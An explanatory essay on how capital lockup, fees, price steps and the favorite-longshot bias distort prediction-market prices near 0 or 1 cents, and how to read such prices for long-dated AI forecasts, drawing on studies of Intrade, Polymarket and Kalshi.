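# Why prediction market prices near 0 or 1 are distorted, and how to read them for AI forecasts

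## What a price means when the money is locked up

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise, so its price lies between 0 and 100 cents. Journalists and forecasters tend to read that price as a probability, taking 30 cents to mean a 30% chance. This does little harm for an election next week, but it is much less reliable for a contract that trades at 3 or 97 cents and pays out years from now. Many questions about the arrival of advanced AI take that form.

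Three platforms matter here. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and takes stakes in a crypto token worth a dollar. Kalshi operates in the United States under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets. Manifold uses play money.

### YES shares, NO shares and the dollar behind them

Each question has YES shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and NO shares, which pay $1 if it does not. According to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, anyone can split a dollar into one YES share and one NO share, and anyone who holds one of each can merge them back into a dollar without waiting for the outcome. Once the outcome is official, holders of the winning share redeem it for $1.

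Splitting and merging keep the two prices tied together. If YES cost 10 cents and NO cost 85, a trader could buy both for 95 cents and merge them into a dollar on the spot. If they cost 10 and 95, the trader could split a dollar and sell the halves for $1.05. Either trade pushes the sum back toward $1. (The tie is not perfect: Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, found cases on Polymarket where the prices did not add up.)

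Splitting also shows what it costs to bet against something. To sell a YES share she doesn't own, a trader splits a dollar into a YES share and a NO share, sells the YES share at the going price and keeps the NO share. If YES trades at 3 cents, she has put down 97 cents for a possible gain of 3, while the buyer has put down 3 cents for a possible gain of 97. This imbalance causes most of the problems with extreme prices.

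### When a price equals a probability

Even ignoring the time money is locked up, a market's price need not equal traders' average belief, as Manski (2004) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Suppose that traders care only about expected profit and each stakes a whole fixed budget. They buy YES if they think the event more likely than the price suggests, and NO if they think it less likely. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three YES shares but only one and a half NO shares. Since there must be equal numbers of YES and NO shares, the market balances only if about two thirds of the money is against the event. More generally, the fraction of traders whose belief exceeds the price p equals p itself, and the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². In Manski's example, a 2002 contract on the fall of Saddam Hussein, a price of 75 cents was compatible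 with a mean belief anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this result depends mostly on traders betting all their money. Traders with logarithmic utility, who value each percentage change in their wealth equally, bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the mean belief, provided that rich and poor traders hold similar views. Under other attitudes to risk, the price and the mean belief typically differ by about a percentage point or less if beliefs are not too scattered. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argued that the price need not be a mean belief so long as it predicts well, and that Manski had not shown that any other method predicts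 better.

I think this is right for most prices, and the dispute would be of mostly academic interest were it not for the extremes.

The two papers differ on prices near 0 and 1. Manski calls such prices very informative because his interval is narrow there, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that forecasts may be weaker close to $0 or $1. Whether the interval looks narrow depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a ratio. At 3 cents it runs from 0.09% to 5.9%, which is less than six percentage points but ranges from one chance in 1,100 to one in 17. Neither model accounts for how long traders' money is locked up.

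### What waiting does to the bet

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives an example. A trader sees a contract at 50 cents and thinks the true probability is 60%. She expects to make 10 cents, whether the payout comes tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents in a bond at 4% would earn slightly more than 10 cents, at far less risk.

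In the general case, let p be the price of a YES share, q the trader's own probability for the event, T the number of years to payout, and r the outside return, meaning what the trader could earn each year on the same money elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to G = (1 + r)^T dollars by the payout date.

A YES share costs p, which would have grown to pG. Its expected payout is q. Buying YES therefore beats the outside return only if

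q > pG.

A NO share costs 1 − p, which would have grown to (1 − p)G, and its expected payout is 1 − q. Buying NO makes sense only if 1 − q > (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

q < 1 − (1 − p)G.

The right-hand sides are the two break-even beliefs. The beliefs between them form a no-trade band, where a trader may disagree with the price but has no reason to trade. Page and Clemen (2013) prove the same result in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, with a discount factor in place of G.

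If a YES contract costs 20 cents and settles in four years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, G is about 1.17. A YES buyer then needs a belief above 23.4%, and a NO buyer needs one below 6.4%. Someone who puts the event at 10%, half of what the price suggests, stays out. The range of beliefs that keeps traders out is always G − 1 wide (17 points here), but at a price of 20 cents, four fifths of it lies below the price. This makes low prices harder to push down than up, and the reverse is true of high prices. Page and Clemen show that, under fairly general assumptions about how beliefs are spread, this asymmetry pulls prices toward 50 cents.

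Suppose a trader is certain that the event will not happen, so q = 0. If the YES price is below 1 − 1/G, buying NO will leave her with less money than investing it elsewhere, even if she is right. The table gives 1 − 1/G for several waiting times.

| Years to payout | Limit at 4% outside return | Limit at 10% outside return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 31.7% |
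| 10 | 32.4% | 61.4% |

The same thing happens to prices near 1. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and must wait four years for the payout, they should pay no more than 85.5 cents for YES, even if they are certain of it.

These figures are limits on correction, not predicted prices. An impossible event four years away won't necessarily trade at 14.5 cents, because someone must still hold the YES shares. A person who buys at 14.5 cents and waits for the payout must believe the event has a 17% chance of happening to expect to break even. If no such people exist, and nobody has another reason to own YES, the price can be well below the limit. But because of the limit, we can't assume that a price of 10 cents is about right just because somebody would otherwise have sold.

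The algebra also assumes a trader who is indifferent to risk and holds the position until the market resolves. Fees widen the band, and interest paid on open positions narrows it.

A long wait for the payout can make NO shares cheaper without making YES shares cheaper. The forum post *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately conclude* explains why. It answers a dare based on a Polymarket contract on a bird flu pandemic, then at 16 cents: bet against it, or concede that your own probability is at least 16%. A reader may do neither. Buying NO turns 84 cents now into a dollar later, which amounts to a loan, and someone who thinks a pandemic unlikely may not want to make that loan. YES buyers face the same wait, but if both shares fell to reflect it, anyone could buy a pair for less than a dollar and merge it at a profit. So a discount on NO has to reappear as a premium on YES.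 The post suggests dropping the rule that ties the pair to $1, so that both prices could fall and their ratio would give the odds.

### The market on the Second Coming

Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" nearly isolates the effect, because hardly anyone trading it can have doubted the answer. Three days after it opened, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman reported in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) that traders had wagered over $100,000 and that the price had touched 5% before settling near 3%.

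Nobody sold it down to zero because a trader who tried would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year to collect about $13,000. With nine months to go and Treasury bills paying 4%, the break-even formula gives a YES price of 2.9 cents, almost exactly the market price. At that price, a trader certain of NO would earn no more by betting on it than by holding the bills.

The YES buyers are harder to explain. Neyman considered three explanations and rejected them all. The buyers might sincerely believe in the outcome, but few people back beliefs that strange with money on a prediction market. They might be betting that Polymarket would settle the question wrongly, but he thought a 3% chance of that was too high, since the company would almost certainly step in to protect its reputation. Or they might be joking, but several had spent hundreds of dollars. The best objection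 was to his argument about wrong settlement. A commenter pointed to a Polymarket contract on a Ukrainian minerals deal that had paid out as YES when no deal had taken place. That is a good reason to worry about settlement in general, though a weaker one for a question this conspicuous.

Neyman favors an explanation from his friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket. In this explanation, people buy YES because they expect NO holders to want their cash back later, perhaps to bet on an election. NO holders can get out early only by selling, and if many sell at once, the price of YES rises. Someone who bought YES at 3 cents might then sell it at 6, even if nobody had come to think the Second Coming was more likely.

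There was a precedent in late October 2024, when Kamala Harris traded at around 0.3% to win safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day the price rose to about 1.5% because NO holders needed money for other bets, and anyone who had bought YES in October could sell for five times what they had paid. These traders evidently compared the return on NO with that on their next good bet on Polymarket, which can pay far more than a Treasury bill. As another commenter noted, buying YES for this reason also carries a risk. The annual return on NO at any given price rises as the deadline approaches. With one month left and 4% available elsewhere, the limit on the YES price falls to a third of a cent, so a YES holder who waits too long for NO holders to sell loses nearly everything.

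Some of the demand for YES probably came from Polymarket's liquidity rewards, which go to traders who keep offers posted. According to a comment under Neyman's post, when the price is below 10 cents or above 90, a trader must post offers on both sides to qualify, so even a complete skeptic has a reason to bid for YES. Another comment says that a leading Manifold trader, who said he knew the largest YES holders, thought Neyman's explanation accounted for part of the demand and the rewards for the rest. This account is secondhand, and it doesn't show how much of the 3 cents came from each.

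Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return resolved to NO. NO had traded around 96 cents for months, a gain of about 4.2% if held to settlement (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). Gebele and Matthes treat such prices as discounted probabilities, meaning the probability multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the wait grows. Bets totaled $3.3 million, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The 5.5% gain went to people who bought NO when the YES price peaked in spring (Parry, 2026, *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*). Both figures look like a bond yield plus a little extra for the risk of keeping money on a crypto platform.

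Prices this low can also move because traders are betting on the price itself. A successor market, on whether the Second Coming would happen before 2027, was hovering around 2.5 cents in early 2026 when a second market opened on whether the first would go above 5%. Traders began buying "yes" shares in the first market, and its price peaked at 4.7 cents on February 10, InGame reported. The second market drew over $665,000 in trades. A reader who took the first market's price for a probability would have concluded that the odds of the Second Coming had nearly doubled.

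### Mowshowitz on markets that take too long

The argument so far has concerned traders who look at a distant market and decline to correct it, but many traders never look. In *Prediction Markets*, the blogger and former gambler Zvi Mowshowitz (2018) lists five things a thriving market needs. Four of them are a precisely defined outcome, a low chance that the bet will be voided, little risk that other traders hold inside information, and enough disagreement or outside interest to give people someone to trade against.

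The fifth is quick resolution, meaning within days or at most a few weeks. Markets that tie up money for months or years "see decisive declines in participation". His evidence is sports betting. A bet on how many games a team will win over a season usually draws about a tenth of the money bet on a single one of that team's games, even though a well-informed bettor can have a large advantage and gets to follow the bet for months. Even during the national college basketball tournament, when many people fill in brackets, the serious money is bet on one game at a time. Presidential elections hold enough interest to support a market, "but only barely", and in his view long-dated markets prosper only in economics, where people already have money riding on the result. Elsewhere they exist mainly so that people can see the odds. This is one bettor's experience and he offers no data for it, but it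 suggests that the formulas, if anything, understate the problem with distant markets, because they assume a trader who has bothered to calculate whether the bet is worth making.

He allows one exception, for markets that are liquid enough and whose prices move quickly enough that traders can treat them as short-term bets and sell long before the event. This doesn't help much when a contract is stuck at 3 cents, because a NO holder who wants to leave early has to find a buyer willing to lock up 97 cents instead.

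## How large the lockup effect is, and what paying interest does

The break-even formulas show when traders will stop correcting a price, but not how distorted prices actually are. Researchers have tried to measure the distortion using old trades from the exchange Intrade, Polymarket data and simulated traders. Their estimates range from less than one percentage point to more than ten, partly because the studies measured different things.

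### Why the pull is toward 50 cents

*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) traces the distortion to the unequal sums at risk on the two sides of a bet. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If YES trades at 18 cents, a buyer pays 18 cents for an expected payout of 20, a gain of 11%. If YES trades at 22 cents, a trader correcting the price has to buy NO at 78 cents for an expected payout of 80, a gain of 2.6%. With a year to wait and Treasury bills at 4%, only the first error is worth correcting. Low prices therefore drift up, and by the same reasoning high prices drift down.

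Antweiler's model also yields the limit of 1 − 1/G derived earlier from the break-even beliefs.

### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen looked for this pattern in 512,612 trades on 1,787 Intrade markets, which ran for 205 days on average. They grouped the markets into 597 contests, because markets on the same election or award are not independent. They then drew ten trades from each contest and estimated how often the event happened at each price.

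Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. In both political and other markets, the gap between price and actual frequency was wider for trades made more than 100 days before expiry than for later trades.

Lockup can't explain all of this bias. Political markets lasted only slightly longer than sports markets on average (257 days versus 236), but the political gap was much larger. The bias was also too profitable for lockup to explain fully. Page and Clemen found it in the first half of their data, then tested a crude rule of buying above 50 cents and selling below on the second half. The rule returned 9.55% on average, and the gain disappeared only at a discount rate of 25%. A trader whose alternative was a savings account should have been willing to make these bets.

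Prices very close to 0 or 1 looked well calibrated, which Page and Clemen's model cannot explain. At a 5% interest rate, the model implies that nobody should trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents with a year or more to go, but people did. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders who remain at those prices may enjoy gambling or want to influence what the price signals to others.

This is less reassuring about extreme prices than it sounds. A contract at 3 cents can't be more than 3 points too high, so the gap has to shrink near zero even if the event is far less likely than the price implies. The estimate at 3 cents also uses trades at prices up to 13 cents, and is probably too imprecise to separate a 3% chance from a 1% chance.

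### Nearly certain contracts on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the cost of waiting. Written as an equation, their discounted probability is

price = expected payoff × D(time),

where D equals 1 at payout and is smaller the longer the wait. The difficulty is that a price of 96 cents may reflect a certain event at a discount, or a 96% event with no discount. To separate the two, they took markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven daily snapshots in a row. At each waiting time, they treated the highest prices as the ones with the least doubt in them, and read D off those.

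The implied return was 3.06%, 4.36% or 6.89% a year, depending on how strictly the authors defined "highest". Any remaining doubt about the outcome also lowers these prices, so the rates are, if anything, too high, as the authors acknowledge.

They then asked whether this discount explains why favorites look too cheap when resolution is far off. Across 154,298 daily prices from 4,273 markets, the gap between payoff and price grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days until resolution, or 6 cents a year. Dividing the prices by D reduced that slope by 48% to 88%. When they estimated D on one set of events and applied it to another, the slope fell by 56% to 93%.

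The evidence is in the discount rates, and the percentages of the gap they remove add less than they seem to because they follow from those rates. If the gap grows by 6 cents a year, a discount of 3% a year will remove about half of it, and a discount of nearly 7% will remove most of it. The lowest of the rates is close to what a Treasury bill pays.

More seriously, the sample leaves out markets whose prices later reversed sharply. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 96 cents with a year to run, and each has a 96% chance of winning, so there is no discount. About four will lose. Their prices will collapse on the way to zero, so the screen removes them. The remaining 96 all pay $1, which makes each look as if it had been 4 cents too cheap. Since a contract with a year left has more time to collapse than one with a month left, the screen could produce a gap between price and payout that widens with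 the wait even if lockup had no effect. Gebele and Matthes assume that uncertainty about the outcome doesn't rise much with the wait among their highest-priced contracts, and support this with a few hand-checked cases such as "Is Earth flat?" The screen affects the rates less than it affects the slope, because a contract that trades at 97 cents a year before payout can't have a discount above 3%, whatever happened to other contracts.

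The equation also cannot hold for both YES and NO. If the event has probability q, the two prices would be qD and (1 − q)D, which add up to D, but merging keeps their sum at $1. A discount on NO therefore means a premium on YES. Gebele and Matthes accept that the unlikely side may be overpriced, and their main test covers only favorites. Near 50 cents there is no favorite, so the discount should disappear.

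Someone adjusting a YES price of 3 cents by hand, with a year to go and D = 0.96, should divide the NO price, 97 cents, by 0.96. The result is slightly more than 1, so lockup alone could account for the whole 3 cents. Dividing the YES price by 0.96 instead gives 3.1%, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

### An experiment with simulated traders

On a real exchange nobody knows the true probability, so Maresca built 400 small markets and set the probability himself, at 5% or 95%. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000, was told to maximize its final wealth, and saw the results of 200 random draws made at the true probability. Half the traders had prompts describing a high tolerance for risk, and half had prompts describing a medium one. Maresca had also tried cautious traders but dropped them because they mostly did not trade.

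The traders had ten rounds. The payout was four days away in half of the markets and two years away in the other half, where cash not spent on contracts could earn 8% safely or an expected 20% at some risk. Half of the markets in each group paid interest on positions at the safe rate.

| | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.05 points | 75% |
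| Two years, no interest | 2.77 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.11 points | 62% |

So the longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between the price and the traders' own reported probability estimates grew by nearly the same amount as the error, which suggests that they could see the price was off but didn't correct it.

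Lockup has a large and clear effect on participation, but its effect on price is less certain. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer instead of the last trade price, the extra error in the final round fell to 0.40 points, which he couldn't distinguish from zero.

Maresca compares his 0.72 points with the 6 points that an extended version of Antweiler's model predicts and concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The comparison has two problems.

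The 0.72 is a rise in the average size of the error in either direction, so it can't be compared directly with the predicted shift of 6 points toward 50%. When prices already miss by two points in both directions, a shift toward 50% partly cancels the errors that point away from 50%. If the errors in the four-day markets were bell-shaped around the truth, a shift of about two points would raise the average error by 0.72. The simulated bias may therefore be about a third of the prediction, rather than a tenth.

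The prediction that a 5% event should trade at 11.5 cents is also odd. At that price, someone who could earn 8% elsewhere would buy YES only if they believed the probability was above 12.4%, but after 200 draws from a 5% event, nearly every trader would estimate it at between 2% and 9%. The model still produces a price because it solves for the point where buyers and sellers balance, however few there are, so it is not surprising that real trades took place at other prices.

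Maresca also compares his result with a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points, which he attributes to Page and Clemen's markets with more than 100 days to run. Page and Clemen show results for those markets only in charts. In their text, 4.7 points is the gap at 20 cents for all markets, and 10.9% is how often political events priced at 20 cents happened. The comparison also mixes different parts of the price scale, because Page and Clemen found large gaps at 20 and 80 cents and almost none at the edges, where Maresca ran his test.

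His own explanation is that distant events are more uncertain, and that earlier studies mistook this uncertainty for bias. But uncertainty alone doesn't make prices miscalibrated. If traders know little about an event, its price should be closer to 50 cents, and 20% of the events priced at 20 cents should still happen.

Simulated trading can show that lockup by itself discourages correction, since everything else is the same in both groups, but not how large the effect is among people. All ten traders were copies of one model, and none traded for fun or to send a message. They also had to take part in every round, so the simulation couldn't reproduce Mowshowitz's complaint that bettors ignore slow markets altogether.

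### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can pay interest on locked money, which otherwise earns nothing. Kalshi began doing so on October 10, 2024, at a rate of 4.05%. As of December 2026, it pays 3.50% on cash and open positions to users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. The rate can change at any time.

Kalshi calculates interest on the market value of a position, so when prices are near 0 or 1, nearly all the interest goes to holders of the more expensive side, who have more money locked up. When YES trades at 3 cents, the NO holder earns interest on 97 cents and the YES holder on 3 cents. The next table shows the highest YES price at which a trader certain of NO would still not buy NO, with and without 3.5% interest.

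| Years to payout | 4% outside return: no interest | 4%: with interest | 10% outside return: no interest | 10%: with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 1.9% | 31.7% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 4.7% | 61.4% | 45.6% |

Paying interest nearly eliminates the lockup effect for traders who would otherwise hold Treasury bills, but most of the effect remains for those who would otherwise hold shares. To help the second group, Antweiler wanted the exchange to invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, with returns that suit each trader's appetite for risk.

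Some evidence suggests that ordinary interest is too little to remove the bias. Intrade paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, yet prices of its contracts far from expiry were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the best traders had better uses for their money. A trader who makes 2% on each of five trades a year earns more than 10%, and she would have to give that up to hold a one-year contract. However, Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if interest helps. The two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

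Polymarket pays a 4% "holding reward", but only on selected markets. In March 2026, 13 events were eligible: seven on American elections, five on whether a national leader would leave office, and one on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None was about AI, so a trader who bet against an early date for advanced AI earned no reward while waiting.

The rewards might worsen the distortion in ineligible markets. A trader can hold equal numbers of YES and NO shares in an eligible market and collect 4% whatever the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that traders who have this alternative on the same platform may demand a higher return before locking up money in a market without rewards. As of June 2026, Gebele and Matthes had not clearly seen this effect in the data.

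### Giving the money back early

An exchange can also release part of the stake before the outcome is known. Manifold has done this by lending traders back some of their play money while the bet stays open. At low prices, loans help NO holders most because they have the most capital tied up. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 post by an adviser to the rival site PlayMoney, notes that at a price of 2% a NO holder needs about 50 times as much capital as a YES holder. It also warns that if the loan or interest depends on the position's current value, a price move against the trader reduces both the position's value and the loan or interest. Kalshi's interest works this way. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 she paid.

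Polymarket has a neater method for questions with several possible outcomes of which exactly one will happen. Suppose that A, B and C are running for an office, and a trader holds NO on A and NO on B. If C wins, both shares pay and she gets $2. If A or B wins, only one of them pays and she gets $1. She is sure of a dollar either way, so Polymarket lets her convert the two shares into a dollar now and a YES share on C. In general, for NO shares on m different outcomes,

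m NO shares = (m − 1) dollars + one YES share on each remaining outcome.

Only the YES shares stay locked up. If the m outcomes are all very unlikely, the whole basket is worth about (m − 1) + D, and the average NO share is worth

1 − (1 − D)/m.

With D at 0.96, a lone NO share on a hopeless candidate would sell for 96 cents. In a race with eight candidates, a NO share on any of the seven hopeless ones should sell for about 99.4 cents. The Polymarket data fit this pattern, with nearly certain prices closer to $1 in markets with conversion, and closer still when there are more outcomes.

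So a 3-cent price on a minor candidate in a crowded race is harder to attribute to lockup than the same price on a single yes-or-no question. Conversion doesn't work for a single question, such as whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2030, because there are no other outcomes to convert into. It doesn't work for a series of deadlines either, because a milestone that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2030, so the outcomes aren't mutually exclusive.

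### Sponsors

In July 2018 the economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, linked to Mowshowitz's list of what a market needs and said that it applied to markets that run on the traders' own money. He wrote that "a lot more becomes possible" with an outside sponsor to pay for them.

Mowshowitz replied in *Subsidizing Prediction Markets* (2018), agreeing that traders will put up with delay and vague rules if a sponsor puts in enough money. He advised removing annoyances first, above all fees, because "people hate fees a lot more than they like getting subsidies". The sponsor could then act as a deliberately simple market maker, for example by offering to buy at 48 cents and sell at 53, with $1,000 on each side, and moving both prices a little after every trade. Better-informed traders take the sponsor's money, and their trades reveal what they know.

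Hanson had already designed an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which always offers a price and has a sponsor to cover its losses. Mowshowitz called it clever but "way too complex to actually work".

Mowshowitz was less hopeful about slow markets, because nothing can make a question about events twenty years away resolve quickly. A sponsor can make the market liquid enough that someone who buys at 50 cents can sell at 75 a year later, and can avoid tying up traders' money once they have locked in a profit, as conversion does. One commenter, who had built software on Hanson's design, thought Mowshowitz was generalizing too much from sports, where bettors want their money back for the next game. The commenter argued that people who commit to a question for six months or a year care more that the exchange settles it correctly.

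A sponsor can do more to correct a price stuck at 3 cents by paying interest to traders than by funding a market maker. A market maker that bids 3 cents for YES gives skeptics someone to bet against, but they still have to lock up 97 cents to gain 3, and they have already turned that bet down. Interest on the 97 cents would raise their return. Polymarket already provides this kind of subsidy by paying holding rewards out of its own treasury, and a sponsor who wanted a better price on a distant AI question could do the same.

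## Fees and the overpricing of unlikely outcomes

Even when interest compensates a trader for waiting, an exchange's fees can exceed the profit on a nearly certain bet. For years PredictIt, an American site for political betting, took 10% of a trader's profits and 5% of any withdrawal. Suppose someone paid 98 cents there for a contract that was certain to pay $1. PredictIt took 0.2 cents of the 2-cent profit, and withdrawing the remaining 99.8 cents cost about 5 cents more. The trader was left with 94.8 cents, a loss of about 3.2 cents.

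The withdrawal charge causes nearly all the distortion from fees because it applies to the whole payout, including the stake. It moves the break-even beliefs as far as a 16-month wait would at a 4% outside return. But it mainly deters people from depositing new money. Someone with 98 cents already on the site must pay 5% to withdraw it whether or not they bet, so the bet still leaves them better off.

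### What Kalshi and Polymarket charge

Both exchanges now charge takers, the traders who accept an offer already posted, according to the same formula:

fee per share = θ × p × (1 − p).

On Kalshi, θ is normally 0.07, according to 0xinsider's *Kalshi Fees Explained*. Makers, who post offers and wait, pay a quarter of that rate in some markets and nothing in the rest. Polymarket never charges makers. It charges takers nothing in geopolitical markets and a rate of 0.05 in technology markets, up from 0.04 before November 20, 2026. Technology markets were free until March 30, 2026, according to Polymarket's *Changelog*. The broker Robinhood charges a flat 2 cents per contract for each purchase or sale, according to the news site InGame (2026).

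The table applies these charges to a certain winner bought at 97 cents in a large order and held until it pays out.

| | Fee per share | Left of the 3-cent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, taker | 0.20 cents | 2.80 cents |
| Kalshi, maker (where charged) | 0.05 cents | 2.95 cents |
| Polymarket technology market, taker | 0.15 cents | 2.85 cents |
| Polymarket, maker | none | 3.00 cents |
| Robinhood, flat fee | 2.00 cents | 1.00 cent |
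| PredictIt's old charges, with withdrawal | 5.29 cents | −2.29 cents |

Under the formula, the fee takes a fraction θp of the possible gain. On Kalshi that is 6.8% at 97 cents and 3.5% at 50 cents, so the fee takes a larger share of the gain on near-certain bets. Unlike a flat fee, though, it can never take the whole gain. Kalshi's fee at 97 cents is 0.2 cents, about what 97 cents would earn in 19 days at 4% annual interest. On a contract with years to run, the fee is therefore trivial compared with the interest a buyer gives up by waiting.

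Fees take a larger share of the gain on very small orders. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains that the exchange keeps ordinary customers' balances in whole cents. Someone who buys a single contract at 97 cents therefore pays 98, losing a third of the possible gain to the fee. On 100 contracts at the same price, the fee is 21 cents out of a possible $3 gain.

### The smallest price step

Prices also move in fixed steps. If the step is 1 cent, an event with one chance in a thousand can't trade below 1 cent, ten times its probability. A skeptic can't push a YES price from 3 cents to 2.5.

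Kalshi and Polymarket have both made their price steps finer near the ends of the scale. Kalshi did so to make prices near 0% and 100% more accurate, according to its *Subpenny Pricing*. Some of its markets now use steps of 0.1 cent below 10 cents, while others still move by whole cents. Polymarket's step is usually 1 cent or 0.1 cent, and it shrinks to 0.1 cent when a price passes below 4 cents or above 96, according to PolySimulator's *Get Tick Size*. A price of 1 cent can therefore mean a probability of about 1% in one market but only be the lowest possible price in another.

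### Which way fees push a price

Unlike lockup, fees mostly don't make unlikely outcomes too expensive. If the price is p and the fee is f cents per share, a YES buyer must believe the probability is above p + f, and a NO buyer must believe it is below p − f. The fee therefore widens the no-trade band equally on both sides of the price, whereas when the price is low, lockup widens it mostly on the lower side.

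*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models a market where traders have logarithmic utility and their beliefs scatter evenly around the true probability. Without fees, the price in this market would equal the true probability. A flat fee of 1 cent pushes prices of the least likely outcomes to about 15% below the true probability. The extra cent raises the amount at risk by a third on a 3-cent contract but by only 1% on a 97-cent contract, so demand for the cheaper contract shrinks more. With Kalshi's fee formula, the lowest prices are only 3% too low, or about a tenth of a cent on a 3-cent contract.

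Buyers of cheap contracts lose a larger share of their money to fees than buyers of expensive ones. Even if 3 cents is the right price, Kalshi's fee costs the YES buyer 6.8% of the stake and the NO buyer 0.2%. A flat fee makes the difference much larger. Kalshi's maker fee was once a flat quarter of a cent, so a bettor buying at 1 cent paid an extra 25%. InGame reports that the professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained about its effect on golf tournaments, where long odds are common.

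Whelan also noticed that fees drive away the traders whose beliefs are closest to the truth, since they have the least to gain. In his model, the price stays accurate because the more extreme opinions on either side cancel out, but he doubted that they always would in practice.

### The favorite-longshot bias

In betting, a longshot is an outcome unlikely to win, and a favorite is one likely to win. The favorite-longshot bias is the tendency for longshots to be priced too high for how often they win, and favorites too low. Researchers have long known of it from racetracks and bookmakers.

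One explanation is that people overweight small chances, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979. Another is that some bettors like long odds and knowingly pay extra for them, as lottery ticket buyers do.

The bias can also arise without any systematic mistake if traders disagree and each has limited money. Suppose beliefs about an event are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, averaging 10%, and every trader stakes the same fixed budget, as in Manski's model. At a price of 10 cents, half the money would go to YES. But YES buyers supply only 10 cents of the dollar behind each contract, so they would want more contracts than NO buyers would. The price has to rise, moving traders from YES to NO, until the two sides balance at 16.7 cents.

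### What Kalshi's buyers earned

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. For each contract they took the last price on the closing day and any price at the same time on each of the ten days before. Counting the YES and NO sides separately gave 313,972 prices, two thirds of them at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

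People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. The losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Takers lost 31% per contract on average and makers lost 10%, though makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

Those percentages make the prices look less accurate than they are. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, the same 2-cent error means that their buyers lose 40% on average, while those who took the other side at 95 cents gain 2.1%. Someone reading a price as a forecast needs the error in cents, and the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their YES prices gives a rough estimate of it. The estimated overpricing at 3 cents is about 1.6 cents, so such contracts would win about 1.4% of the time. The line is useless below 2 cents, because it implies negative probabilities there.

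Jonathan Becker's study of 72.1 million Kalshi trades also found that unlikely outcomes were overpriced, but by less. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, whereas the fitted line would give about 3.4%. Takers overpaid for YES at long odds. Different weighting may account for some of the gap between the studies. Becker counts trades, so busy markets dominate, while Bürgi and colleagues give a contract with $1,000 of trading the same weight as one with $1 million.

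### Why lockup can't be the cause

The Bürgi study uses only prices from the last ten days before a market closed, and the bias appears on each of those days. Over ten days, 97 cents invested at 4% a year earns about a tenth of a cent. Tying up money until the market closes could explain an error of 1.6 cents only if traders could earn about 80% a year elsewhere. One day before closing, the required return would be far higher.

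So Kalshi has a bias that lockup didn't create. This bias helps fill a gap in the lockup argument, which explains why skeptics don't sell an overpriced contract but not why anyone buys it. People who overestimate small chances, or enjoy long odds, are natural buyers. Prices end up too high even in markets that close next week, where skeptics can bet against these buyers at little cost. Skeptics would do this far less in a market that closes in five years, so the combined error there could be larger, though not necessarily the sum of the two effects.

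### Misjudgment, spreads or price steps

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain the pattern. Traders in it either accept an offer or post one as "makers", and those with the strongest opinions accept. When disagreement among traders was the only cause, the model predicted that makers would profit most on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on them. The model fit the data once it also assumed that the average belief was shifted 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%.

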